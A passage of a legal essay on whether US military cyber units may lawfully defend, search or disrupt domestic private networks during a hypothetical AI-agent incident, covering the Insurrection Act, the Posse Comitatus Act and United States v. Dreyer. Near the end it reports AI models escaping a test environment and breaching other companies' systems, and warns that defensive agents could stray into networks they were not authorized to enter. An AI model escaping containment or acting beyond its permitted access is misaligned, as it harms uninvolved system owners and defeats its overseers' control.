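This debate matters less for an AI incident than one might expect, because the most promising trigger is section 252, where even Braver would defer to the president. That deference covers facts, though, and judges would ordinarily still decide questions of law, such as whether software can be an "unlawful obstruction." Whether the agent had really made it impracticable to enforce the law is much more a question of fact, and the president would have an advantage there, particularly if the evidence was classified.

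Timing would also help the president. California sued over the Los Angeles deployment on 9 June 2025, two days after the president's order, and won a temporary restraining order on 12 June. The Ninth Circuit put the restraining order on hold almost immediately. The example incident lasts 72 hours, so even a court that moved as quickly might not rule until the incident was over.

### Why section 12406 is a poor substitute

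Section 12406 looks like an easier option because it does not require a proclamation and avoids the political drama of invoking the Insurrection Act. It lets the president federalize the National Guard in any of three situations, which Somin quotes: an invasion or danger of invasion by a foreign nation, a rebellion or danger of one, or an inability "with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". President Trump relied on it in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago.

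The third situation lost most of its usefulness on 23 December 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Illinois*. The president had called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect immigration agents and federal property around Chicago. The government asked the Court to suspend a lower court's order against the deployment. The justices refused by six votes to three, according to Just Security.

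The case depended on the phrase "regular forces". The government said it meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, so the president could call up the Guard whenever those officers could not cope. The majority concluded that it probably means the regular military, so a president could call up the Guard only when unable to execute the laws even with the Army and the other services. The majority added that this test probably makes sense only where the military could legally execute the laws, and the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military from doing so.

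The president therefore needs other legal authority, such as the Insurrection Act, before he can use this part of section 12406. But the Insurrection Act already lets him call up the Guard, so section 12406 now adds very little to it for law enforcement.

Alito objected that someone can be "unable" to do a thing because the law forbids it. In ordinary English, a driver whose licence has been suspended is unable to drive to work. But the Posse Comitatus Act nearly always prevents the military from enforcing the law, so on this reading a president would nearly always be "unable" to enforce the law with it, and the ban on military policing would, oddly, become the reason for calling up the Guard. His stronger objection was that Illinois had accepted the government's definition of "regular forces" in the lower courts and changed its position only after the justices asked for more briefs.

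Kavanaugh agreed with the majority about "regular forces" but worried about going further. He imagined a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia before the regular military could arrive. He wrote that, under the majority's reasoning, the president presumably could not use this provision to federalize the Guard even then. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented separately, thought the statute raised as many questions as it answered. The decision is preliminary, and the Court could change its view after full argument. Until then, Kavanaugh expected lower courts to follow it in similar cases.

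The government has also argued that section 12406 is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Judge Breyer rejected this in his September 2025 ruling on Los Angeles. In *Trump v. Illinois* the majority wrote that the president had "not invoked a statute that provides an exception", which implies that section 12406 is not one. Alito found that surprising, because the Posse Comitatus Act allows whatever an Act of Congress expressly authorizes, and section 12406 allows the president to call up the Guard in the numbers he considers necessary to "execute those laws".

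His argument has some force, because those words do describe a law enforcement purpose. But a power to call troops into service does not obviously let them do what the law otherwise forbids them to do. If it did, a president could avoid the Insurrection Act's conditions by using section 12406 instead. Alito also doubted whether the Posse Comitatus Act applies to federalized Guard members, since the Act lists the services by name and omits the Guard. The government would need to win one of these arguments before it could use federalized troops for police work under section 12406.

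The Ninth Circuit narrowed the "rebellion" ground on 23 October 2026, when it rejected the president's claim about Los Angeles and, Somin reports, adopted a restrictive definition of the word. The decision had little immediate effect because the deployment had already ended, but it would matter in an AI incident. A president who could not call days of violent protest a rebellion would have trouble applying the word to software of unknown origin.

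The remaining ground is invasion. If a foreign state had launched the agent, officials might argue that it had invaded 40 company networks. But the word usually means armed forces entering a country, which is very different from a program running on rented American servers. The argument would be stronger if intelligence showed that the attack was preparation for a conventional one, because the statute also covers a danger of invasion.

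Even if the president successfully invoked section 12406, it would provide authority over only National Guard members, not the regular personnel of Cyber Command. Doing so could also take a Guard cyber team away from a governor who was already using it. California told the courts in 2025 that its Guard members help protect the state against cyber threats, and that the deployment in Los Angeles was diverting them. In the example incident, the president might federalize the technicians whom the governor of Ohio had sent to repair a hospital's network, which would bring them under the Posse Comitatus Act.

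## May military cyber units defend private networks?

Cyber Command defends the military's own networks and, on orders from the president or the Secretary of Defense, may operate on networks abroad. No statute plainly lets it act on a private network inside the United States without the owner's consent. With consent it may do much more, though the Posse Comitatus Act still bars it from police work.

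### What Congress has authorized

The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022) directs the command to plan and coordinate military operations in cyberspace to "defend and advance national interests", in collaboration with domestic and international partners. That wording suggests that the command can cooperate with American companies but has no power over them.

For operations abroad, the executive branch relies partly on the president's constitutional powers. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, explained this basis in a speech to a Cyber Command legal conference, later published as *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). According to Lawfare, Ney argued that the president may order cyber operations below the level of war to advance national interests, and may go further to defend the nation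 and federal people and property. An operation to protect a private hospital would have to count as defence of the nation.

The main statute is 10 U.S.C. § 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them in defence of the United States and its allies. The 2015 version covered only responses to malicious activity by a foreign power. In 2018 Congress broadened the mission and kept such responses as one example. The current text has no geographic limit, so a government lawyer could argue that it covers operations on a server in Virginia.

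Section 394's rule of construction is a serious obstacle to that argument. Nothing in the section may be construed "to authorize specific military activities or operations", so it can hardly be the express authorization that the Posse Comitatus Act requires. The same rule also bars reading the section as a limit on the Secretary's existing authority, so section 394 does little to settle whether military cyber units may defend private networks at home.

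Congress has also passed three narrower authorities, which the Code prints as notes to section 394.

| Year | Who must be responsible | Where Cyber Command or the military may act |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, through an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks on the US government or people | "Foreign cyberspace" |
| 2022 | Any foreign power, through such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure | "Foreign cyberspace" |
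| 2023 | Mexican criminal organizations whose smuggling, trafficking or other illegal activities cross the southern border | Not specified |

In the example incident, the 2018 and 2022 laws could let Cyber Command disrupt a server abroad that was sending instructions to the AI agent, if the president found that a foreign state was conducting such a campaign. The laws would not cover action against the copies in Virginia and Ohio, even if those copies were doing all the damage.

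The 2023 law is less clear. Congress had written "foreign cyberspace" twice before and left it out this time, which might mean that it wanted the military to follow smugglers' communications across the border. But operations under this law must comply with section 394 and support other federal departments, and the law does not mention the Posse Comitatus Act, arrests, or searches. It would matter in the example incident only if a Mexican criminal organization had launched the agent.

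Congress does not appear to have amended section 394 since 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no change to it. The 2026 act prohibited spending money to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander unless certain conditions are met, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

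In its laws on domestic cyberattacks, Congress has mostly expected the military to wait for a request before helping. In 2018 it ordered a pilot programme to model attacks on critical infrastructure, so that the Pentagon could respond better when civil authorities asked for support. The programme was to draw on exercises that the Army Cyber Institute had run with New York and Houston.

### The hacking statute

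A military team on a private network must also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. Congress passed it in 1984 to fight computer crime and protect government systems, and later expanded it considerably, as Picard recounts in the *National Security Law Journal*. The Act, codified as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, makes it a crime in various circumstances to access a computer "without authorization". The team therefore needs an exemption unless the network's owner has authorized its access by inviting it in.

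The U.S. Code's *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a US intelligence agency. The exemption does not mention the armed forces. The National Security Agency is an intelligence agency, and its director has usually commanded Cyber Command as well, so officials might be tempted to assign the job of defending private networks to the agency's staff. But separate rules restrict what intelligence agencies may do inside the United States.

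The government could reply that Congress did not mean an ordinary criminal statute to cover military operations. That argument is persuasive for operations abroad, because otherwise section 394 would affirm operations that are federal crimes. It is weaker for domestic operations, which Congress has not affirmed in any comparable way. The statute's exemption for police and intelligence agencies also suggests that Congress expected government hackers to need an exemption.

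A military unit could instead claim to be helping the FBI with exempt law enforcement activity, but it would then come close to admitting that it was executing the laws.

The White House seems to have had the exemption in mind in August 2026, when it created a programme for vetted private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) places these operations within "investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement", which closely follows the exemption's wording. It also requires compliance with the hacking statute. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security run the programme. In the public text, the Pentagon's role is mainly to help keep agencies' operations from interfering with one another.

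### Six kinds of help

The table ranks what a military cyber unit might do for a private network, from least to most intrusive. It applies when the president has not invoked the Insurrection Act and the unit cannot rely on the military purpose doctrine.

| Act | Posse Comitatus Act | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | No violation | Does not apply |
| Advising | Rarely a violation | Does not apply |
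| Working on a network at its owner's request | Allowed for repair; risky once the team gathers evidence | No violation within the limits of the owner's permission |
| Blocking traffic | Depends on whether the people cut off have agreed | Depends on whose equipment does the blocking |
| Deleting code without the owner's consent | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |
| Disrupting a domestic operator's systems | Violation | Violation on the text, though the government might dispute it |

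No court appears to have applied the Posse Comitatus tests to a military operation defending a private network, so these ratings are predictions.

### Sharing data and giving advice

A military unit that tells a company which internet addresses the AI agent is using is only passing on information, as the Air Force did in *Hartley*. It does not access the company's network, so it needs neither a warrant nor the company's consent. The 2018 law on the four named states expressly lets the Secretary arrange to exchange threat information with companies that take part voluntarily.

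Getting information back from companies could be harder. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary process for sharing threat data with the government and protects participating companies from some lawsuits. A stopgap measure keeps those protections in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. If the protections lapsed, a hospital's lawyers might spend the first hours of an incident deciding whether to share any data.

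Advice to a company is probably legally safer than advice to the FBI. The Wounded Knee judges worried about a colonel influencing a police operation, but a hospital engineer who follows a sergeant's advice about a firewall is not enforcing any law. If officials told the hospital that it would lose federal money unless it followed the sergeant's instructions, however, the advice would really be an order, and a court might well find compulsion.

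### Working on a network by invitation

Cyber Command already runs "hunt forward" operations abroad, in which its teams look for intruders on partner countries' networks at those countries' invitation. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to write a standard framework for these missions, covering how to select them and which agreements the partner country must make beforehand. The notes to section 394 do not appear to include a similar framework for missions on private networks in the United States.

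Within the United States, a military cyber team needs authority to help a private company, even if the company invites it. A civilian agency would normally request the help from the Defense Department. In *Air Force Cyber Law Primer*, Davis calls such help "Defense Support to Cyber Incident Response" and discusses it alongside the military's other support for civil authorities.

The network owner's consent largely settles whether a military team's access is illegal hacking, but it matters less under the Posse Comitatus Act, which has no exception for consent. A soldier who searches a house with the owner's permission is still conducting a search. Consent helps mainly under the compulsion test, because the company can tell the team to leave. Under the direct-involvement test, copying a hospital's logs for prosecutors is still investigation, even if the hospital agrees to it.

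A simple division of labour would avoid much of this problem. The hospital can give its own logs to the FBI, since it is free to report a crime, and the military team can restore the system without handling evidence for a prosecution.

Consent also extends only to what the owner controls. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. Similarly, the company that owns the Virginia data centre can let a team inspect its own cooling system and network equipment, but it may not be able to permit a search of a server that a customer has rented. Its contract with the customer might settle the matter. Many such contracts let the provider suspend an account that is attacking others, but that right does not necessarily include letting soldiers read the account's contents.

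### Blocking traffic

Whether a team may lawfully block traffic depends on where the block is and who asked for it. If a company asks the team to set the company's firewall to refuse connections from the Virginia servers, the company is choosing whom to deal with and the team is configuring equipment at its request, so neither the compulsion test nor the hacking statute should be a problem.

The case is different if a military team works further upstream, inside an internet provider, and cuts off all traffic to the Virginia data centre. The provider may have consented, but hundreds of unrelated customers who rent servers in the data centre have not. Under *Bissonette*, those customers might have a good argument that the military had actually restrained them. Their argument would be weaker if the provider had decided on the block and used military advice only to choose which addresses to include.

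A request from the FBI would bring the military closer to a police operation, so it would not remove the problem. The president also has emergency powers over communications under section 706 of the Communications Act, but these raise separate questions.

### Deleting code without the owner's consent

The FBI has removed malicious code from private devices several times without asking the owners, and it gets warrants to do so.

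In the PlugX case, hackers working for the Chinese government had infected thousands of Windows computers, usually without their owners' knowledge. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found a way to command the malware to delete itself. The FBI tested the commands and concluded that they did not disrupt the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. According to the Justice Department, the FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine warrants from the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025.

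Other operations have used similar methods:

- In 2023, an FBI tool made the Snake malware overwrite vital parts of itself. A magistrate judge in New York had issued a search warrant authorizing remote access, according to the Justice Department.
- In January 2024, a court-authorized operation neutralized a network of hundreds of small office and home routers under the control of Russian military intelligence, according to the Justice Department.
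- In April 2026, the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, which sent commands to hijacked routers in the United States. Russian military intelligence had compromised routers in more than 23 states. The commands collected evidence about the hackers, restored the routers' settings and closed the hackers' way in. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* put the number of devices in the thousands.

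A magistrate judge's warrant ordinarily covers only the judge's own district. For PlugX, the Justice Department relied on Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, according to The Stack. That rule lets a judge authorize remote searches in other districts if someone has used technology to hide the computers' location, or if the case concerns criminal hacking that has damaged computers in five or more districts.

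Critics think this gives owners too little protection. The warrant for a 2023 operation against the Qakbot botnet was only five pages, according to Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023). Lawfare argues that search warrants provide too little judicial review of operations that wipe code from Americans' devices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told TechTarget that such warrants give the government access to thousands of innocent people's computers without prior notice. It acknowledged, however, that the access in the PlugX case was extremely limited.

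If soldiers had sent the PlugX commands, the three Posse Comitatus tests might have produced different results. Nobody ordered the owners to do anything, and they lost only software they did not want, so the operation might have passed the compulsion test. It would probably have failed the direct-involvement test, because the FBI carried out the deletion under search warrants and the Justice Department called it a "law enforcement operation". If soldiers had done the whole thing, it would also have been hard to argue that the military had not pervaded the operation. Failing one test would be enough to violate the Act in the Ninth Circuit, but Virginia and Ohio are in other circuits.

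The government's best answer is that the Fourth Amendment covers searches by all federal officials, so an act that needs a warrant is not necessarily police work. That argument would be strongest for an operation that only deleted code and gathered nothing about who wrote it, unlike Operation Masquerade, whose commands also collected evidence.

A warrant would not let soldiers do the deleting, because exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act must come from the Constitution or an Act of Congress, not a judge's order. The military could still lend the FBI a tool and explain how it works, leaving FBI agents to run it under their own warrant. In a similar arrangement, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the Defense Department, helped with testing in Operation Masquerade. The laboratory is part of a university, so its involvement raised fewer questions than a military unit's would.

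### Disrupting a domestic operator's systems

Disabling the accounts and computers of an American who launched the AI agent would be the most intrusive of the six acts. The military would be using digital force to make someone in the United States stop doing something. That is compulsion under *McArthur* and direct involvement under *Red Feather*, and the target has not consented. The text of the hacking statute also prohibits it.

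A military team could lawfully do this only under the Insurrection Act or another exception, or perhaps under the military purpose doctrine if the operator were working for a foreign state.

### Would these limits stop a president?

Jason Healey, who helped create the world's first cyber command in 1998, and Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, doubt that any of these limits would hold. Healey and Rosenzweig (2025) argue in *Coming Soon?* that a president who ordered offensive cyber operations on domestic networks would face few legal or procedural obstacles. In their view, the limits on cyber units are only as strong as the limits on other troops, so if the president can send an infantry division to stop an "invasion" or insurrection, little prevents him from sending Cyber Command too. The Pentagon had already confirmed that it was using offensive cyber operations against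 smugglers at the southern border.

They describe five options, ordered from "merely worrying" to "outright tyrannical". In the mildest, cyber forces would watch government networks for employees who seem to oppose the president's policies. They say the law would permit this monitoring, and they are largely right, because departments have broad authority over their own networks. Punishing employees for what they said would raise separate questions.

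Governors, perhaps under White House pressure, could also use National Guard cyber units against smugglers and migrants near the border. The Posse Comitatus Act would not apply, as Healey and Rosenzweig note, but the hacking statute might. That statute exempts a state's law enforcement agencies, and a Guard unit may not count as one.

Healey and Rosenzweig's argument is weaker for regular forces. They suggest that Cyber Command could bypass the Posse Comitatus Act by using its "warfighting Title 10 authorities" to disrupt migrants' networks north of the border. But Title 10 status brings troops under the Act, so the government would have to show that the operation had a military purpose or find an express exception. The 2018 and 2022 cyber laws apply only to foreign cyberspace. The 2023 law on Mexican criminal organizations would give the government a better argument, but they do not mention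 it. Three months after they wrote, Judge Breyer rejected a similar attempt to justify police work by troops with an implied power, although his injunction is on hold.

They also suggest that the government could use the military anywhere within 100 miles of the border, where it has unusual powers of search and where two-thirds of Americans live. Those powers belong to immigration officers and mainly concern vehicles and people crossing the border. In *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a roving patrol more than 20 miles from Mexico could not search a car without a warrant or probable cause. Powers that do not allow that search are a poor basis for letting soldiers into a company's servers.

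The most extreme option is to invoke the Insurrection Act and use military cyber units against protesters or political opponents. This option has the strongest legal basis, because a valid invocation lifts the Posse Comitatus Act's restrictions. Defense One's *Could Trump Deploy US Cyber Command Against Protestors?* raised this possibility in 2020. It accepted that the hacking statute, the surveillance laws and the Bill of Rights would still apply, but noted that section 253 lets the president use "any other means". Government lawyers could argue that it would be strange to let soldiers shoot insurrectionists but not disrupt their computers.

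Healey and Rosenzweig go too far, however, when they describe the Insurrection Act as letting presidents declare enemies "without restrictions or even explanations", a reading they admit is "far from clear". The Act sets conditions. In the Chicago and Los Angeles cases, courts have since shown some willingness to check whether similar conditions in section 12406 were met, although judges might defer more to the president under the Insurrection Act.

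Their practical argument is much better than their legal one. Courts may rule too late to matter, as the Ninth Circuit did on the Los Angeles deployment, and a cyber operation would be harder to challenge. California could see that the president had called up its troops, but a company with a failing server might never learn that the military was responsible. The Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation, but the notice can be classified and comes too late to prevent damage.

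Public evidence since then does not show that the prediction has come true. The August 2026 programme puts civilian agencies in charge and covers only foreign groups. A company that unintentionally targets a system in the United States must stop and report it. These rules are some evidence that the administration still sees a legal boundary at home, but the evidence is limited because the memorandum has a classified annex and does not govern what the military does under other orders.

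### The 40 company networks

Suppose 30 of the 40 companies in the example incident ask for help, six refuse it and four do not answer. Cyber Command could send all 40 a technical description of the AI agent within the first hour, and its engineers could advise any company that wanted to talk.

A civilian agency could ask the Defense Department to send teams to help the 30 willing companies. Each company would sign a permission naming the systems the team could enter and the changes it could make. The teams could remove the agent, restore the hospitals' records and help the companies' own engineers block connections from Virginia and Ohio. The teams would leave the FBI to collect evidence directly from the companies.

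The six that refused might have good reasons. A hospital, for example, could reasonably fear that strangers would break a system keeping patients alive. The military could not override that refusal without a separate legal basis, even if the hospital's infected machines were attacking the other 39 networks. The other companies could block the hospital's traffic, and the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant.

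The four silent companies are the closest match to the FBI's earlier cases, since their owners may not know that anything is wrong. But the FBI might not be able to act in time. In the Qakbot operation, agents acted four days after getting the warrant, and that delay alone is longer than 72 hours. The PlugX commands worked because investigators had studied the malware and tested a way to delete it. If an AI agent rewrites itself, the FBI might have no reliable command to send. The government could also have trouble relying on the five-district provision of Rule 41(b)(6), because it requires an investigation of criminal hacking. A judge might accept in the first hours that someone had probably committed a crime, but would be less likely to do so once engineers had strong evidence of a malfunction.

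The August 2026 programme would not fill this gap, because it authorizes operations against foreign criminal groups, and an AI agent acting on no one's orders is not a group. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a 2026 incident that the programme would not have covered either. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and breached other companies' systems while pursuing a narrow task.

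Military teams might use their own AI agents, since human engineers could struggle to keep up on 30 networks at once. According to Just Security, operators can lose control of such agents and cause damage beyond the intended target. Losing control also carries a legal risk here. If an agent followed the intruder from a willing company's network into one of the six that had refused, it would be entering without authorization, and if it deleted code there, it would be doing something the FBI needs a warrant to do. The team would need a technical barrier to keep its agents inside the networks whose owners had agreed.

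## May the military collect data from domestic networks?

Before anyone can remove the AI agent in the example incident, someone has to find out which machines it is on and where it came from. The military may look for the agent on military systems and may usually accept information that a company offers, but it generally may not search civilian computers for evidence of crimes. The closest precedent is *United States v. Dreyer*, in which a Navy investigator searched for illegal files on computers across a state.

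### From Georgia to Washington State

Steve Logan was a civilian special agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) in Brunswick, Georgia. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Michael Dreyer* (2015), he and two other agents began investigating online child pornography in 2010. The next year, NCIS agents in Washington State asked him to look for it in that state.

Logan used RoundUp, a program designed for a police task force. It compares the "hash values" of files that people are offering to share against those in a database of known child pornography. A hash value is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a file's contents and that can be used to identify the file. RoundUp can limit a search to a geographic area, and Logan set it to cover the whole state, but it cannot distinguish service members' computers from civilians'.

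RoundUp found a computer offering several of the known files, and Logan downloaded two images and a video from it. He had the computer's internet address but not its owner's name, so he asked for a subpoena, writing that the area's military "saturation" made a military suspect likely. The FBI sent the subpoena to Comcast, an internet provider, which identified Michael Dreyer of Algona, Washington.

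Dreyer had once served in the Air Force but no longer had any military connection. Logan sent a report to his NCIS colleagues in Washington, who passed it to the local police. The police obtained a warrant, searched Dreyer's home and arrested him. A federal jury later convicted him of possessing and distributing child pornography, and the judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

### The 2014 ruling

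All three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel in *United States v. Dreyer* (2014, Justia) agreed that Logan had broken the restrictions on military policing. The government argued that Logan had a military purpose, because sailors who share child pornography violate military law. Judge Marsha Berzon accepted that he could investigate sailors, but he did not know whether any of the computers he searched belonged to one.

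The government also pointed out that Dreyer's address appeared to be within thirty miles of several military installations. Berzon replied that a circle of that size includes Seattle, Tacoma and much of the state's civilian population. About 0.4 per cent of adults in the town RoundUp had identified worked for the armed forces, the same share as nationwide. She wrote that the government's theory would let Navy agents stop suspected drunk drivers in downtown Seattle in case one turned out to be in the military.

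The panel also voted two to one to suppress the evidence, which would have stopped prosecutors from using it. Under *United States v. Roberts* (1986), that remedy required "widespread and repeated" violations. Berzon thought Logan's work met the test because he routinely monitored every computer in an area and had taken part in at least twenty other child pornography investigations. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld added that the Navy had repeated the violation against everyone in Washington who used the file-sharing network. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain dissented on the remedy. He thought three agents on one team and a fourth in Kentucky did not amount to a widespread problem, and that suppression would probably free a man whose guilt was clear.

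No federal court had excluded evidence on this ground before, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed a brief supporting Dreyer when the government tried to overturn the ruling. State courts in Hawaii and Oklahoma had done so. Just Security's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Unlawful Surveillance, and the Exclusionary Rule*, written by a former clerk to Berzon, describes *Dreyer* as about as strong a case for suppression as federal courts had seen, but treats whether the remedy should ever be available as the harder question.

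### The 2015 ruling

In March 2015, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case en banc (before a larger panel) and barred courts in the circuit from citing the first opinion as precedent. The eleven-judge panel ruled on 4 November. Eight judges found a violation, but no judge voted to suppress the evidence.

Judge Morgan Christen, writing for the majority, concluded that Logan's work had pervaded the police operation, which is enough to fail one of the three court tests. The government argued that NCIS had merely transferred information to the police. But Logan had testified that his "investigation" was "active", and the military's own rules barred its personnel from acting as investigators for civilian law enforcement. His report was also the basis for the warrant.

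Logan's civilian status did not help the government. The majority reaffirmed an earlier decision that the restrictions limit the use of "the strength and authority of the military", and Logan was using the Navy's authority. An agency in the Ninth Circuit therefore could not avoid *Dreyer* simply by assigning the same search to a civilian analyst, regardless of the Justice Department's position on civilian employees.

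Logan broke the rules under what is now section 275, not the Posse Comitatus Act, a criminal statute that did not yet name the Navy. Kleinfeld relied on that omission in 2014 when he argued that suppressing evidence was about the only deterrent judges had, since Navy personnel could not go to prison for such violations. His argument is weaker now that the Act covers the Navy, although prosecutors would still have to prove that a violation was willful.

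On the remedy, Christen blamed institutional confusion for the violation and said the Navy should have a chance to correct itself. The government's lawyers had told the court that the military was already changing its practices, and the Defense Department had issued new regulations in 2013. I find this the least convincing part of the opinion, because Logan had testified in a Missouri case that NCIS put no restrictions on him even after the 2014 ruling, and a lawyer's assurance is weak evidence against that. The assurance still persuaded Berzon, who changed her vote but warned that suppression would be appropriate if the violation happened again.

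Judge John Owens (2015), in *United States v. Michael Dreyer*, argued that courts should never suppress evidence for a Posse Comitatus violation unless Congress tells them to. The Supreme Court had suppressed evidence for breaches of statutes only when important Fourth or Fifth Amendment interests were involved. Congress had written suppression into the wiretapping laws, but had chosen criminal penalties for the Posse Comitatus Act. Berzon answered that the Act implements a principle already in the Constitution, that civilians and not soldiers should enforce civilian law. The Supreme Court had been narrowing the use of suppression for years (Ryan, 2015, *United States v. Dreyer*). That trend favours Owens's position, but the majority's view remains the Ninth Circuit's rule.

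Judge Barry Silverman, joined by Judge Consuelo Callahan, saw no violation. He compared Logan to a Navy shore patrol that visits a public bar to look for misbehaving sailors, notices a civilian committing a crime and calls the police. He added that anyone with the right software could have found Dreyer's files. But Logan's search was more like a patrol that checked every bar in the state without knowing whether sailors drank in any of them. Kleinfeld, who wanted to free Dreyer, had also used the shore patrol example, but to contrast it with what Logan did. He accepted that the military may report crimes it comes across during real military work.

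### What separates threat data from evidence

Whether a military search is lawful depends heavily on whom it targets. In *United States v. Hitchcock* (2002), NCIS could investigate a civilian drug dealer because a Marine was reselling his LSD on a base. In *United States v. Chon* (2000), NCIS could look for stolen military equipment. Christen allowed that a search around a remote base might be lawful if it covered only an insignificant number of civilian computers. By the same reasoning, Cyber Command has a strong case for scanning military networks but a much weaker one for scanning those of 40 private companies.

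It also matters what the search is for. RoundUp's method would work almost unchanged for finding copies of an AI agent, because security software routinely uses hash values to recognize malicious files. Logan, however, was looking for people who had broken the law. A team trying to protect hospitals would be looking for infected machines, whose owners may have done nothing wrong. The same data could serve either purpose:

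| Data | Use as threat data | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Address of an infected server | Warn the owner or block traffic | Find out who rented the server |
| Hash values of the agent's files | Look for other copies | Link the original to a suspect's laptop |
| Login records | Close the account the agent is using | Prove when a customer launched it |
| Instructions sent to the agent | Predict what it will do next | Prove what the customer intended |

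No statute draws this line, and one analyst could cross it in an afternoon. Stopping before learning anyone's name might not be enough. The 2014 panel thought Logan had exceeded his authority even before he discovered that Dreyer was a civilian, because his search was too broad from the start.

Finally, a judge would ask who started the investigation. Logan's team "spearheaded" it, in Christen's word, and the police did little more than confirm Dreyer's address before seeking a warrant. By contrast, in *Hayes v. Hawes* (1990), Navy agents helped police investigate drug dealing at a mall across the street from a naval base. The Seventh Circuit found no violation, although the agents made the undercover purchase themselves. The mall's link to the base probably also mattered, since a sailor had bought drugs there. A request from the police does not make every military investigation lawful, and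 if the FBI asked Cyber Command to find out who rented the Virginia servers, the military would still be doing detective work.

*Dreyer* does not bind courts in Virginia or Ohio, but the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, took a similar view in *United States v. Walden* (1974). Marines had worked undercover to catch shop employees making illegal gun sales. The court held that the Marines had violated Navy regulations, and it also declined to suppress the evidence.

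### Passing on what the military already knows

Section 271 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the military give police what it learns during its normal operations. Suppose the AI agent tries to enter a Navy network, and the Navy's ordinary security logs record the attempt and the name of the account the agent used. The Navy could give those logs to the FBI, even if they pointed to a civilian in Ohio.

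Subsection (c) of the statute goes further for intelligence, requiring the Secretary to ensure that police promptly receive any that is relevant to law enforcement, to the extent consistent with national security (FindLaw, *10 U.S.C. § 271*). An intelligence unit that had already identified the agent's operator would therefore have some duty to tell the FBI.

Section 271's power to share information would not have made Logan's search lawful. The 2014 panel reasoned that because the investigation itself was unlawful, it did not matter whether the Navy could ordinarily share what it learned.

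The Department of Defense Instruction also prohibits missions "for the purpose of routinely collecting information about U.S. citizens". Planners may consider police needs, so the Navy could keep its logs in a format the FBI can read. But if the Navy left a vulnerable server online for an extra week so that the FBI could learn more about the Ohio customer, it would be collecting evidence on purpose.

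### Can people challenge military surveillance?

Dreyer could challenge Logan's search in court because it had led to his imprisonment. People who merely suspect that the military is watching them have a much harder time doing so.

After President Johnson sent troops to help control riots in Detroit in 1967, Army leaders decided they needed better information for future deployments. Army Intelligence began collecting reports on public activities that might lead to disorder. Most of the information came from the news media and other publications, but agents also went to public meetings and wrote down who spoke and roughly how many people came. The Army sent the reports to posts around the country and stored them in a computer at Fort Holabird, Maryland. It reduced the programme after Congress took an interest in 1970.

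In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, a lawsuit by people who said the programme discouraged them from exercising their right to free speech. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "allegations of a subjective 'chill'" were not enough, and that the plaintiffs needed to allege a specific present harm or a threat of a specific future one. Their lawyer had weakened their case by conceding that they were not themselves "cowed and chilled". Burger distinguished the case from earlier free speech cases in which the government's power had been "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory". Judge Van Sickle repeated those words three years later in his compulsion test for Wounded Knee.

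Writing for the Court, Burger expressed no view on whether the surveillance was proper. He wrote that courts could still hear claims from people who had been injured, or were about to be, by unlawful military activity. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, found no law that authorized the Army to watch civilians. He argued that Congress's constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces lets the military govern itself but not the public.

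TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, reports that a federal appeals judge later relied extensively on *Laird* in a challenge to government surveillance, and criticizes the decision as unclear. In the example incident, a company that discovered Cyber Command had scanned its servers would probably need to show more than unease to challenge the scan in court. If the scan had crashed a hospital's medication system, the hospital would have a concrete injury. But most of the people whose computers Logan searched presumably never found out, and a harmless scan would be just as hard to notice.

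Private network data may still give plaintiffs a better argument than the plaintiffs in *Laird* had. The lower court there compared the Army's information to what a good newspaper reporter could gather, and a reporter cannot read a cloud company's customer logs.

### Other limits on collecting data

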